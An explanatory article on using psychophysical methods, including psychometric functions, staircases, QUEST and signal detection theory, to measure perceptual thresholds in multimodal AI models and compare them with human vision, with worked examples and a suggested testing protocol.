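# Psychophysical methods for comparing machine vision with human perception

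## What is psychophysics, and what could it tell us about machine vision?

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how physical stimuli relate to what an observer perceives. An experimenter changes one property of a stimulus in small, known steps, records the observer's answer at each step, and works out where perception begins to fail. In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) credit the method with the discovery that a single photon can stimulate a receptor in the retina, and with criteria for diagnosing prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise faces. They then apply it to neural networks. Researchers now also use it on multimodal models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. The method is useful to overseers, the people or institutions that act on a model's reports, because they need some idea of what the model can and cannot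 make out in a picture.

Suppose an experimenter shows a volunteer a grey screen with faint vertical stripes and asks whether stripes are there. The experimenter uses five levels of contrast (how far the light and dark bars differ from the average grey) and shows each level 100 times. The volunteer might say "yes" 4 times at 0.5% contrast, 16 times at 1%, 50 times at 2%, 94 times at 4% and all 100 times at 8%. A plot of the "yes" answers against contrast forms a curve that starts near zero, rises steeply and levels off.

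The striped screen is the stimulus, and contrast is its strength. The observer is the person or model that answers. The curve is the psychometric function, which relates stimulus strength to the probability of a given answer. Strictly, the function is a rule inside the observer that nobody can inspect, so experimenters have to infer it from many trials, as *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* explains.

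The threshold is the stimulus strength at which the observer reaches a level of performance set by convention. If that level is "yes" half the time, the threshold here is 2%. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* gives 50% as an example for yes/no tasks and 75% correct for forced choice, in which the observer must say which of two intervals contained the signal and would score 50% by guessing. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, here 1/0.02, or 50. An experimenter obtains the contrast sensitivity function by repeating the measurement with finer and finer stripes. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* describes this procedure for any animal that can report a grating.

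Experimenters rarely test every stimulus strength equally often. Many use a staircase, which makes the next stimulus harder or easier depending on the previous answers. A volunteer who tends to say "yes" will seem more sensitive than they are, so signal detection analysis separates sensitivity (d′) from the criterion, the amount of evidence an observer needs before saying yes.

### How images and video reach a model

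The volunteer looks at the screen, while a multimodal model receives input that has already gone through several conversions, any of which can destroy the stripes.

Most such models have three parts, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists as a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *Event-Priori-Based Vision-Language Model for Efficient Visual Understanding* (2025) describes the steps in one of them, Qwen2-VL. Software first resizes the image and cuts it into square patches that do not overlap. The vision encoder turns the patches into numerical vectors, and a small network then merges neighbouring vectors. The language model processes the merged vectors alongside the words of the question, without access to the pixels.

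Resizing an image can by itself determine the result of an experiment. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude models process an image as patches of 28 by 28 pixels, up to 4,784 of them in the newer models and 1,568 in the others, and larger images are shrunk to fit. A frame of 3840 by 2160 pixels becomes 2576 by 1449 in the newer models and 1456 by 819 in the rest. Stripes that repeat every four pixels in the original would then repeat every 2.7 pixels in the newer models, where they can survive, but every 1.5 pixels in the others. A pixel grid needs at least two pixels per repeat to show stripes, so in the smaller image they turn into a false, coarser pattern or into even grey, in which case a model that answers "no stripes" has described its input correctly.

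Ordinary documents have the same problem. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels. Neither side exceeds the older models' 1,568-pixel limit, but the page needs 2,145 patches, which is too many, so it is shrunk to 924 by 1307. Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible. OpenAI also resizes images, and its *Image input token and cost calculator* applies the rules for each model.

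Image detail that survives resizing can still be lost in the encoder. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next with pairs of striped gratings whose light and dark bars were swapped. It compared the vectors just after the image was split into patches with the final vectors, called visual tokens, that are passed to the language part of the model. When more than two stripe cycles fell within the area of one token, the early vectors for the two gratings were clearly different, but the final ones were nearly identical. The strength of the pattern also fell, to 0.447 of its input value at eight cycles per token, compared with 0.995 for a uniform area. These results come from one model and concern very fine detail, but threshold experiments usually test fine detail.

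The projector, or connector, may also be at fault, though the evidence is more mixed. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied three models with 576 patch vectors per image. LLaVA's connector keeps all 576, Qwen2.5-VL's reduces them to 144, and Idefics2's to 64. The study compared which other images lay closest to a given image before and after this step. In LLaVA and Idefics2, roughly half of these neighbours changed, and the vectors became worse at retrieving photographs of the same bird species. In Qwen2.5-VL, almost 90% changed, yet retrieval improved, with the share of searches that had a correct match in the first five results rising from 11.7% to 26.4%. So a connector can rearrange information thoroughly without making it less useful, and the number of vectors is a poor guide to how well a model sees.

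A model can also fail to use information that its encoder has preserved. Another experiment in *ResVision* used strips ten tokens wide, each containing between 6 and 20 objects. A simple classifier recovered the exact number of objects from the final visual tokens on every test strip. When the model was asked to count them, it was right at least 93% of the time when there was less than one object per token. At one object per token it was right on 4 of 15 strips, and above that it was right on none. The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on this task and had only seven numbers to choose from. Still, the classifier's success shows that the visual tokens contained the count, so the model's errors were not caused by the encoder losing it.

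Video loses much more information than a still image before it reaches the model. According to Google's guide for its Gemini models, the system by default takes one frame per second and gives each frame 66 or 258 tokens, depending on the resolution setting. The setting that Google's *Media resolution* recommends for a single still image allows up to 1,120 tokens. From a recording at 30 frames per second, the model receives only one frame in 30. An event that lasts three tenths of a second has about a 30% chance of being captured, and a wheel that turns exactly once a second appears to stand still. Google warns that fast action may lose detail. Users can change the frame rate, and several recent Gemini models have an "agentic" mode in which the model chooses which stretches to inspect and how densely. A motion experiment that keeps the default therefore tests the setting rather than the model's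 ability to perceive motion. The frame rate matters most for shapes defined by motion, which cannot be seen in any single frame.

### Why a score is not a threshold

Developers usually compare models by benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that differ in many ways at once, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. A psychophysical threshold is instead a value on a physical scale, such as the contrast or size below which performance fails.

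In a hypothetical test, two models each view 500 pictures of stripes, 100 at each of five contrasts, and must say whether the stripes are in the left or right half of the picture. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Percentage correct at a contrast of | 16% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 98 | 52 | 50 | 80 |
| Model B | 84 | 82 | 80 | 78 | 76 | 80 |

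Both models score 80% overall. Model A is nearly perfect down to 4% contrast but performs at chance at 2%, with a threshold (at 75% correct) of about 3%. An overseer could therefore accept its reports on clear pictures and ignore them on faint ones. Model B gets roughly one answer in five wrong at every contrast, so raising the contrast would hardly help, and something other than faintness must be causing most of its errors. Yet B has the better threshold by the usual convention, because its accuracy never falls to 75% in this range, so a threshold needs to be read alongside the full curve.

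The score also depends on the mix of contrasts in the test set. If nine tenths of the pictures came from the three higher contrasts, A would score 94.5% and B 81.5%. If nine tenths came from the two lowest, A would score about 56% and B 77.5%, so the ranking would reverse even though the models are the same.

Real benchmarks show the same unevenness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests many separate perceptual abilities, and on its hardest counting ability models score between 4.6% and 27.5%, even as their overall accuracy rises. Models with similar overall scores can have quite different weaknesses. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018) describes cases in which people and models had both reached the ceiling of a dataset, but curves of accuracy against stimulus strength showed a clear gap between them. A breakdown by category like *HumanSightBench*'s can show that models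 are weak at counting, but not the number or density of objects at which they start to fail.

### What a map of machine vision would contain

Enough such curves would map the thresholds, biases and error patterns of models and people along visual dimensions such as contrast, size, fineness of detail and speed, using the same stimuli for both. Experimenters have to vary each dimension while holding the others constant. *Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal LLMs on Small Visual Objects* does this with text, changing its quality, its size, its location and the number of distracting objects one at a time.

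Some psychophysical experiments use stimuli that have no correct answer. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used pictures that blend a duck with a rabbit in five proportions, and fitted psychometric functions to the share of "rabbit" answers from 19 people and from vision models. The point at which an observer switches from one answer to the other is a bias, and two observers may differ in it while being equally sensitive to changes in the blend. In other experiments, observers estimate magnitudes. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) treats the model as such an observer and fits the law ψ = kI^α, where I is the true magnitude, ψ the reported one and k a constant. Reports grow in proportion to the stimulus when the exponent α is 1, and more slowly when it is below 1, so that doubling the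 stimulus less than doubles the report.

A model's results can differ from the human curves in three ways, and an overseer would want to treat each one differently.

A model may miss things that people see. Small objects are a common example, and *Exploring Perceptual Limitations* found that several widely used models have trouble with them. Enlarging the picture may help, and a person who checks the original will notice what the model missed.

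A vision model may detect things that people miss. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models tested were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, but some were more sensitive to very fine ones. Human checks are of little use when a model detects a pattern that the person checking can't see.

A model may also see something different from what people see. Herrington and Swift (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested a depth cue that people use without effort, the blur along the edge where one surface overlaps another. The models' answers were systematically biased, probably because they followed a verbal rule (a sharp edge means a closer object) rather than what was in the image. Such a bias is hard for an overseer to detect, because the answers come with a sensible-sounding reason and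 may well be right whenever the rule and the image agree.

One ability can fall under more than one of these headings. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, reports that models kept counting accurately where people would lose count, but models scored very poorly on counting in *HumanSightBench*. The studies used different pictures and models, so the disagreement may have more than one cause, but the collapse at one object per token in *ResVision* suggests that crowding is part of it. These data are probably not suited to answering whether models can count in general.

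### From rendered objects to questions in words

Comparisons of people with vision models go back at least to 2000, but the early ones used small sets of stimuli. Systematic comparisons began with the 2016 framework of RichardWebster and colleagues, who tested five convolutional networks, the dominant type of image-recognition network at the time. They rendered 40 three-dimensional objects from many random angles and distances. For each object, they found the view that each network classified correctly with the highest score, which they called its preferred view. Starting from that view, they rotated, shrank or blurred the object step by step and plotted the network's accuracy at each step as an item-response curve. Because a program had drawn each scene, they knew exactly what had changed when a network failed. They ran similar tests on photographs.

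In one task, each network had to match a picture to one of two alternatives. When objects were shrunk to 20% of their original size, their structure was still clearly visible, but accuracy fell to about 60% or lower in all five networks, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The networks' accuracy curves had much the same shape throughout, which the researchers attributed to shared training data.

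People did better in most of the comparisons. The exceptions were photographs with reduced contrast, and images with raised brightness, where the network VGG-19 was ahead by about 9%. The human data are limited. The 24 participants (21 for contrast) had five trials per condition at a single strength, so the plots show human results as points rather than curves. Participants saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, and the photographs came from the set the networks had trained on. Both facts may partly explain why a network appeared to outperform people.

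The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a "yes, I see stripes" answer from a convolutional network, because the network only produces scores for a fixed list of categories. RichardWebster and colleagues used those scores in one task and correlations between internal activity patterns in the other. Later studies of contrast sensitivity trained a separate classifier on a network's internal activity or measured distances between its vectors. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues object that such results mix the network's perception with the experimenter's choice of readout.

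Multimodal models removed that obstacle, which is a large part of why interest has returned. An experimenter can show a model a picture and ask whether it contains a pattern, as with a human volunteer. This requires no access to the model's internals, so the method also works on commercial systems. Wick calls it a sharp and inexpensive probe, and found that the number of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working towards its answer, can stand in for reaction time. Like human reaction time, the token count rose with the number of items when the target was defined by a combination of features, and stayed flat when a single feature distinguished it. But each extra item added more tokens when the target was present than when it was absent, whereas in people each extra item adds more time when the target is absent.

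Questioning a model in words adds a confound, because its answers can depend on the phrasing. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues asked their question in 25 ways, swapping "pattern" for "structure" or "motif", adding "visible" or "discernible", and changing the word order. LLaVA-1.5 answered fairly consistently, but the InternVL2.5 models often changed their answers with the phrasing even though the stimuli stayed the same, which shifted their estimated contrast thresholds.

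## How is a perceptual threshold measured in a model?

The thresholds that shifted with the wording came from the method of constant stimuli. This is the procedure from the striped-screen example, with the stimulus strengths fixed beforehand and shown in random order. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026), for instance, people judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. The share of dots moving together was one of seven values between 0% and 100%. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used 160 contrasts, evenly spaced from 0 to 80%.

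Counts give a threshold directly only if one of the tested strengths happens to sit on it, so experimenters fit a smooth curve through them. A common choice for contrast is the Weibull function:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

Here P(c) is the probability of a "yes" at contrast c. The parameter α sets the curve's position, and β sets its steepness. When c equals α, P(c) is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, whatever the value of β. The 50% threshold is α(ln 2)^(1/β). For the volunteer with the striped screen, α = 2.4% and β = 2 fit the responses and give a threshold of 2%, the contrast at which the volunteer said "yes" half the time.

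This curve starts at 0 and ends at 1, and many observers do neither. In a forced choice between two options, the floor is 50%. At the other end, people blink or press the wrong key even when the stimulus is obvious. Two more terms allow for this:

P(c) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)(1 − exp(−(c/α)^β))

The guess rate γ is the curve's floor, as in the version in *Learning to Observe* (2019), and the lapse rate λ is the distance between the curve's ceiling and 100%. Leaving out λ can shift the estimated threshold, because a curve that has to reach 100% can fit a few errors on easy stimuli only by becoming shallower.

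Garbled or incomplete answers can distort a model's measured threshold. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured the smallest image changes that 20 models would report. For several models, most of them small, over 80% of the responses were invalid, which raised their measured thresholds. Those thresholds therefore have little to do with how well the models perceive the changes.

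Suppose a model classifies pictures by whether faint stripes are in the left or right half, with 200 different pictures at each of four contrasts.

| Contrast | Correct out of 200 | Proportion correct, p | Corrected for guessing, F = 2p − 1 | −ln(1 − F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 111 | 0.555 | 0.11 | 0.117 |
| 2% | 136 | 0.680 | 0.36 | 0.446 |
| 4% | 183 | 0.915 | 0.83 | 1.772 |
| 8% | 200 | 1.000 | 1.00 | (infinite) |

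If there are no lapses, the last column equals (c/α)^β, so it should grow by a factor of 2^β each time the contrast doubles. It grows by factors of 3.8 and then 4.0, so β is about 2. The 4% row then gives (4/α)² = 1.77, so α is 3.0%. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to F = 0.5, so the threshold is 3.0% × √0.693, or 2.5%, although none of the pictures had that contrast.

A more careful way to do this is maximum likelihood, in which software searches for the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. Wichmann and Hill (2001) describe how priors can constrain the fit, for example by keeping λ small.

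### Staircases

The method of constant stimuli wastes trials on levels far from the threshold. In hearing tests, for example, sounds that are clearly audible or clearly inaudible do little to improve the estimate, according to lab notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. A staircase places most of its trials near the threshold.

In the simplest staircase, one-up-one-down, the stimulus gets one step weaker after each "yes" and one step stronger after each "no". This brings it toward the level that gets a "yes" half the time, and it then hovers around that level. *Perceptually-Guided Adjusted Teleporting* (2026), a virtual-reality study with human participants, used this rule because constant stimuli would have needed many trials for a coarse result. It ran one staircase from above and one from below until each had made five reversals (changes of direction).

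The one-up-one-down rule fails in a forced choice between two options because a guessing observer is still right half the time, so the track can drift down until the stimulus is invisible. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes a family of rules that target other levels of accuracy. Under two-down-one-up, the stimulus gets weaker after two correct answers in a row and stronger after any error. If the observer is right with probability p, the probability of two correct answers in a row is p². At 90% correct, the next move is downwards 81% of the time, and at 60% correct, only 36% of the time. The track settles where moves in both directions are equally likely, at p² = 0.5, or 70.7% correct. Slides by Tan and Pizlo add a version that requires four correct answers in a row, which settles where p⁴ = 0.5, or 84.1% correct.

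The following track uses two-down-one-up, with each contrast level about 1.4 times the next.

| Trials | Contrast | Answers | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4% | right, right | down |
| 3–4 | 2.8% | right, right | down |
| 5 | 2% | wrong | up (first reversal) |
| 6–7 | 2.8% | right, right | down (second reversal) |
| 8–9 | 2% | right, right | down |
| 10 | 1.4% | wrong | up (third reversal) |
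| 11 | 2% | wrong | up |
| 12–13 | 2.8% | right, right | down (fourth reversal) |
| 14–15 | 2% | right, wrong | up (fifth reversal) |

The reversals happened at 2, 2.8, 1.4, 2.8 and 2%, with a mean of 2.2%. The curve fitted to the 800 answers above also passes 70.7% at 2.2%, which is better agreement than 15 trials would usually give.

Studies differ in how they calculate a threshold from a track. *MAME* (2025), a study of how people compare synthesised images, averaged the last five reversals and also fitted a curve to all the trials. In a 2009 message to a mailing list, Kaernbach preferred to average every level after the fourth reversal. He also recommended a different rule for changing the level, his weighted method, which moves the stimulus after every answer but in unequal steps. To reach 75% correct, the stimulus drops by one unit after a correct answer and rises by three after an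 error, so that the average drop and rise balance at that point (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3).

Bayesian methods use all the earlier answers, while a staircase uses only the last one or two. The best known is QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, and *jsQUEST* is a version for online experiments. The experimenter starts with a prior, a guess at how probable each possible threshold is. After every answer, the program multiplies each probability by the chance of getting that answer if that threshold were the true one. QUEST belongs to the maximum-likelihood family that King-Smith (1994) describes, in which the program sets the next stimulus at the threshold that currently seems most likely. *Multisensory Integration and Sensory Substitution Across Vision, Audition, and Haptics* (2025) tested human participants, took the prior from a short staircase, and had stable QUEST estimates after 30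 trials.

A drawback of such methods is that they need an assumed slope. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* could choose one from the spread of slopes in a human population, but an experimenter testing a newly released model has no such population to draw on. Watson's *QUEST+* extended the method to estimate slope and lapses as well, or a whole contrast sensitivity function. *ALINE* (2025) found QUEST+ less good at estimating guess and lapse rates, because it uses its trials to estimate the threshold and slope.

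### What changes when the observer is a model

All these methods assume that an observer's responses to the same stimulus can vary. A person who sees the same faint stripes twice may say "yes" once and "no" once, because the nervous system adds noise. The standard description is d = Δ + ε, where Δ is the evidence in the stimulus, ε is the noise, and d is the value the observer uses to decide.

A model has no such ε at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* that identical inputs lead to identical logits, the scores a model gives to its candidate answers. Showing the model one image 100 times therefore produces the same answer 100 times. A plot of how often it gives a particular answer at each contrast jumps between 0 and 100%, with no slope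 to fit.

They solved this by redrawing the task-irrelevant details of the images on every trial. In the contrast task, the model saw two patches of random noise and had to pick the one with the higher contrast. The average contrast of the pair stayed at 0.28, the difference between the patches was the stimulus strength, and each trial had fresh noise. In a size task, each of two circles shifted by up to 6 pixels in each direction. In a shape task, the object also varied by up to 6% in size. Each new image shifts the model's evidence slightly toward one answer or the other, so the variation in these details serves as ε.

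This works, but the slope of the curve now reflects how much irrelevant details sway the model, and the experimenter decides how much those details vary. With the same model, shifts of 60 pixels would probably give a flatter curve than shifts of 6. The threshold would rise too, since a noisier observer needs a stronger stimulus to reach 75% correct. Human observers have internal noise as well as noise from the stimulus. Using the same images for people and the model at least equalises the stimulus noise.

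Raising the temperature also produces varied answers. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) ran its open-weight models at temperature 1.0 with a fixed random seed for each trial. The randomness enters when the model picks a word, after it has processed the picture. With two possible answers, the probability of one is 1/(1 + exp(−D/T)), where D is its logit minus the other answer's logit and T is the temperature. Halving T doubles the curve's slope at the midpoint, so the slope depends partly on a software setting.

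*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* similarly drew one random answer for each duck–rabbit picture from each image classifier's probabilities, and repeated this to create one simulated participant for each person in the study. Most classifiers had steeper curves than the people. The study mentions internal noise and human fatigue as possible reasons, but the result must also depend on how extreme each network's output probabilities are, which training partly determines.

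Models do not get tired and each trial takes little effort to run, so a model can be given many more trials than a person. Each person in the duck–rabbit study judged 300 pictures. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues asked each model 40,000 questions at every level of fineness, using 10 noise images for each combination of contrast and prompt. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) collected 478,880 responses. Unlike with a person, an experimenter can also ask a model each question in a new conversation, so that earlier trials cannot influence later ones.

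A more serious difficulty is that a model's curve may not rise steadily. Chen and colleagues compared an original image with increasingly distorted versions until the model first reported a difference. They found that a model could report a difference at one level of distortion and none at the next, stronger level, so they accepted a level as the threshold only if the model also reported a difference at the next two levels.

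A staircase can miss a dip in accuracy as contrast increases. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time at 2% contrast, 60% at 4% and 95% at 8%. A two-down-one-up track that starts at 8% will probably settle between 4% and 8%, while one that starts at 2% will go lower. Both tracks look normal, and neither reveals the dip. Some Bayesian methods can allow for a non-monotonic curve, but the experimenter has to suspect it in advance.

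A measured threshold also depends on how the question is worded. Chen and colleagues found that naming the type of distortion in the question lowered the just noticeable difference by an average of 38% for blur and 68% for banding across four models. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which is sensible only if the prompts ask the same thing. Theirs included "Is there a noise on the image?" and "Is there a composition on the image?", which an observer with perfect eyesight might well answer differently. Some of the instability they measured may therefore come from real differences in meaning. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), which tested models on eye-chart symbols, controlled the wording more closely by using two prompts that differed only in whether they included a rule for working out a symbol's direction.

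Resizing matters because it changes the scale of the stimulus. The vision encoders that Chen and colleagues list have input sizes from 224 to 512 pixels a side, so one model may shrink a 256-pixel test image that another enlarges. A model also has no viewing distance, so Hernández-Cámara and colleagues assumed 64 pixels per degree of visual angle to plot models and people on the same axis. A different assumption would shift the models' curves along that axis.

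Finally, ordinary image files store brightness in only 256 steps, which limits how faint the test stripes can be. Around a mid-grey of 128, one step is a contrast of about 0.8%, and stripes fainter than about 0.4% round to plain grey. The 0.5% stripes that the volunteer saw 4 times in 100 would reach a model only as thin lines at the peaks of the bars. The spacing of the test levels can be just as limiting. The lowest contrast above zero in the 160-step grid is about 0.5%, so the grid cannot properly measure sensitivities above 200.

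### Grid or staircase?

Adaptive methods such as staircases save participants' time, which is the main constraint when testing people. For most models, it is better to test a dense grid of stimulus levels. This shows the whole curve, including dips and ceilings, and all the trials can run in parallel. Staircase trials must run in sequence because each stimulus depends on the previous answer.

Adaptive methods become useful again when each call is expensive, as with long videos or models that reason at length, or when several properties vary together. Testing ten levels on each of five dimensions takes 100,000 trials, even with only one image per combination. *NEST* (2024) uses a neural network to approximate the psychometric function and choose informative trials. It reports accuracy comparable to existing procedures with significantly fewer trials.

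Published work on multimodal models in 2025 and 2026 mostly uses fixed sets of stimuli, and staircase or QUEST runs on these models are hard to find. Kumaran and colleagues fixed their levels in advance, spacing them most closely around the decision boundary. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* used eight pairings of value ranges, with six random samples from each. The upward search by Chen and colleagues comes closest to an adaptive procedure, because the model's answers determine when it stops.

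In *Dynamic Computerized Tumbling-E Testing for Temporal Reliability of Human Sequential Perceptual Decisions*, Sandhu and Hu (2026) ran a staircase with comparison to AI in mind, in which people reported which way a letter E pointed as its size changed. But they removed the records under AI and test identifiers and reported only human data, and their record of which answers were correct was unusable. Although they describe the letter size as converging near normal visual acuity, only 0.6% of the steps went to a larger letter. Once a staircase reaches a threshold, it goes up as well as down, so the letters may have kept shrinking until the session ended.

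### A protocol

The following procedure suits a model that answers questions about still images at moderate cost. The numbers of levels and images are reasonable starting points, not standards.

1. Use a forced choice, such as left or right, and swap the answer labels on half of the trials. Kumaran and colleagues let the letter M stand for the left patch on half of the trials and for the right patch on the others, so that a preference for a letter could not pass for a preference for a side.

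2. Find the range with a small pilot, for which a staircase will do. Then choose eight to ten strengths that run from chance to near-perfect performance, with the closest spacing around the threshold. The range can differ a great deal between models. On a scale from square (0) to circle (1), Qwen 2.5 switched from "angular" to "round" at 0.73 and Gemma 3 at 0.38. Kumaran and colleagues tested about 0.12 either side of each boundary, so the two ranges did not even overlap, and a shared set of images would have to span both. If the curve is flat, report that there is no threshold. As *Psychlab* (2018), a set of psychology tasks for artificial agents, explains, a flat curve means that the property has no effect on performance.

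3. Draw the images at a size the model accepts without resizing, save them in a lossless format, and check that the faintest pattern is still there after rounding.

4. Make about 100 versions of the image at each strength, with new noise, positions or other irrelevant details. Record the random seeds, and state how much each detail varies.

5. Write at least three prompts that ask the same thing in different words. Ask every question in a new conversation at temperature zero, and count invalid answers separately from wrong ones.

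6. Fit a curve for each prompt, with γ fixed at the chance level and λ free but small. Plot the raw proportions beside the curve. If they dip, report the dip, because a single threshold would hide it.

7. Put an interval around the threshold by bootstrapping: draw a new sample of images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, refit the curve, do this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the thresholds. Keep all the answers about one image together, since they are not independent. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) refitted each resample from three random starting points and kept the best fit, which guards against mistaking a poor search for real uncertainty. For the worked example above, with its threshold of 2.5%, the interval would run from roughly 2.2% to 2.9%, even with 200 images per level.

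8. Show the same files to people, with the same question. The open code behind *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* makes this easy for 25 illusions, because it redraws each one from a few parameters and a seed. Participants in the duck–rabbit study used their own devices, including phones, which may be acceptable for telling ducks from rabbits. Faint contrasts need a calibrated screen at a known distance. Fit the human answers in the same way as the model's, even when they come from an older experiment. Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, compared a model built on image statistics with earlier human judgements of scatterplots. The earlier study had used a different criterion for its thresholds, so they refitted the human answers with the Weibull function before comparing the two.

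## How can poor sight be told apart from a biased answer?

The experimenter in the striped-screen example never showed the volunteer a blank screen. The volunteer said "yes" to half of the 2% stripes, but that means little without knowing how often they would say "yes" to a blank screen. The threshold would be 2% whether they said "yes" to 2 of 100 blank screens, which would mean they see the stripes fairly well and answer cautiously, or to 40, which would mean they are close to guessing.

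Signal detection theory separates poor sight from biased answers using the number of hits ("yes" when the signal is present) and false alarms ("yes" when it is absent).

### Two distributions and a cut-off

The theory assumes that every trial gives the observer some amount of evidence, a single number x. Over many trials, the values of x form two overlapping bell curves, one for trials with a signal and one for trials without. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and their centres lie a distance d′ apart. With zero placed halfway between the centres, the curves sit at +d′/2 and −d′/2. The observer says "yes" whenever x exceeds a cut-off, the criterion c. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this model for a recognition-memory task, in which the signal is an old item, and gives the hit rate H and false-alarm rate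 F as

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v. Its inverse, z, turns a proportion back into a position on the curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both equations gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other removes c, and adding them removes d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

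The volunteer with 2 false alarms has a d′ of 2.05 and a c of +1.03, which indicate good sight and a strict criterion. With 40 false alarms, d′ is only 0.25 and c is +0.13.

Because a model at temperature zero has no noise of its own, its d′ describes the model and the picture set together.

The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a "yes" to each count and one trial to each total. Zhou (2026) needed it in *FearCaut-Qwen* for a system built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that flags unsafe buildings in photographs taken after earthquakes. The system flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. The corrected rates, 10.5/38 and 0.5/29, give a d′ of 1.52 and a c of +1.35, so the system separates the two groups moderately well but needs strong evidence to flag a building. The d′ is only a rough figure,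 because the corrected value depends on the number of buildings. Flagging 100 of 370 unsafe buildings and none of 280 others would give the same raw rates but a corrected d′ of 2.3.

### A fix that mostly moved the criterion

POPE is a widely used test that asks whether objects are present in an image, with questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Developers call a "yes" about an absent object a hallucination. In *CAST*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations by steering a model's internal activity towards the pattern it shows when writing a caption. They published full counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the "popular" version of the test, which has 500 photographs, each with three questions about objects that are there and three about common objects that are not.

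| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hits out of 1,500 | 1,360 | 1,277 |
| False alarms out of 1,500 | 274 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 88.6% |
| z(H) | 1.32 | 1.04 |
| z(F) | −0.91 | −1.41 |
| d′ | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| c | −0.21 | +0.18 |

False alarms fell by more than half, but the model also missed 83 more objects. Moving only the criterion, with d′ still at 2.23, would have cut false alarms to 147. So the criterion accounts for about four fifths of the fall, or nearer three quarters if the gain in d′ is counted first. Li and colleagues rightly present these counts as evidence that their fix reduces a bias towards "yes", but the counts are much weaker evidence for their claim that it also improves fine-grained perception.

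The starting point is in doubt, because the main results in the same paper give the unmodified model an accuracy of 81.88% on this subset. Together with the F1 score (a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms), this implies about 1,091 hits and 135 false alarms, which would give a d′ of 1.95 and a c of +0.37. Compared with those values, the fix raised sensitivity by about half a unit and made the model *readier* to say "yes". The main results used randomly sampled answers, which adds errors but does not obviously explain why the bias would reverse.

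*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate run of the same model, with results closer to the first baseline. The run's accuracy of 87.97% and 52.1% share of "yes" answers imply a d′ of 2.36 and a c of −0.11. So the unmodified model may already have been almost as sensitive as the fixed one.

The test's answer key has errors too. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong, against 1.7% of the "no" labels. Under the original labels, an observer who answered every clear question correctly would get a d′ of about 3.2 and a c of +0.34 on the popular version. The errors make every observer look less inclined to say "yes" than it is. LLaVA's original leaning towards "yes" was therefore probably stronger than its measured c of −0.21, and its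 c of +0.18 after the fix may not reflect a leaning towards "no".

### When one cut-off is not enough

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates describes an observer's performance at only one cut-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. Very strict cut-offs give points at the bottom left, and very lax ones give points at the top right. If the observer has no sensitivity, the curve is a straight diagonal. The curve bows further towards the top left as sensitivity increases. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 to 1 for observers at or above chance. This area equals the probability that a random trial with a signal produces more evidence than a random trial without one.

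People can produce a whole curve by rating their confidence, because each step on the rating scale acts as another cut-off. With a model, the experimenter can subtract the score of the word "no" from the score of the word "yes" and vary the cut-off applied to the difference.

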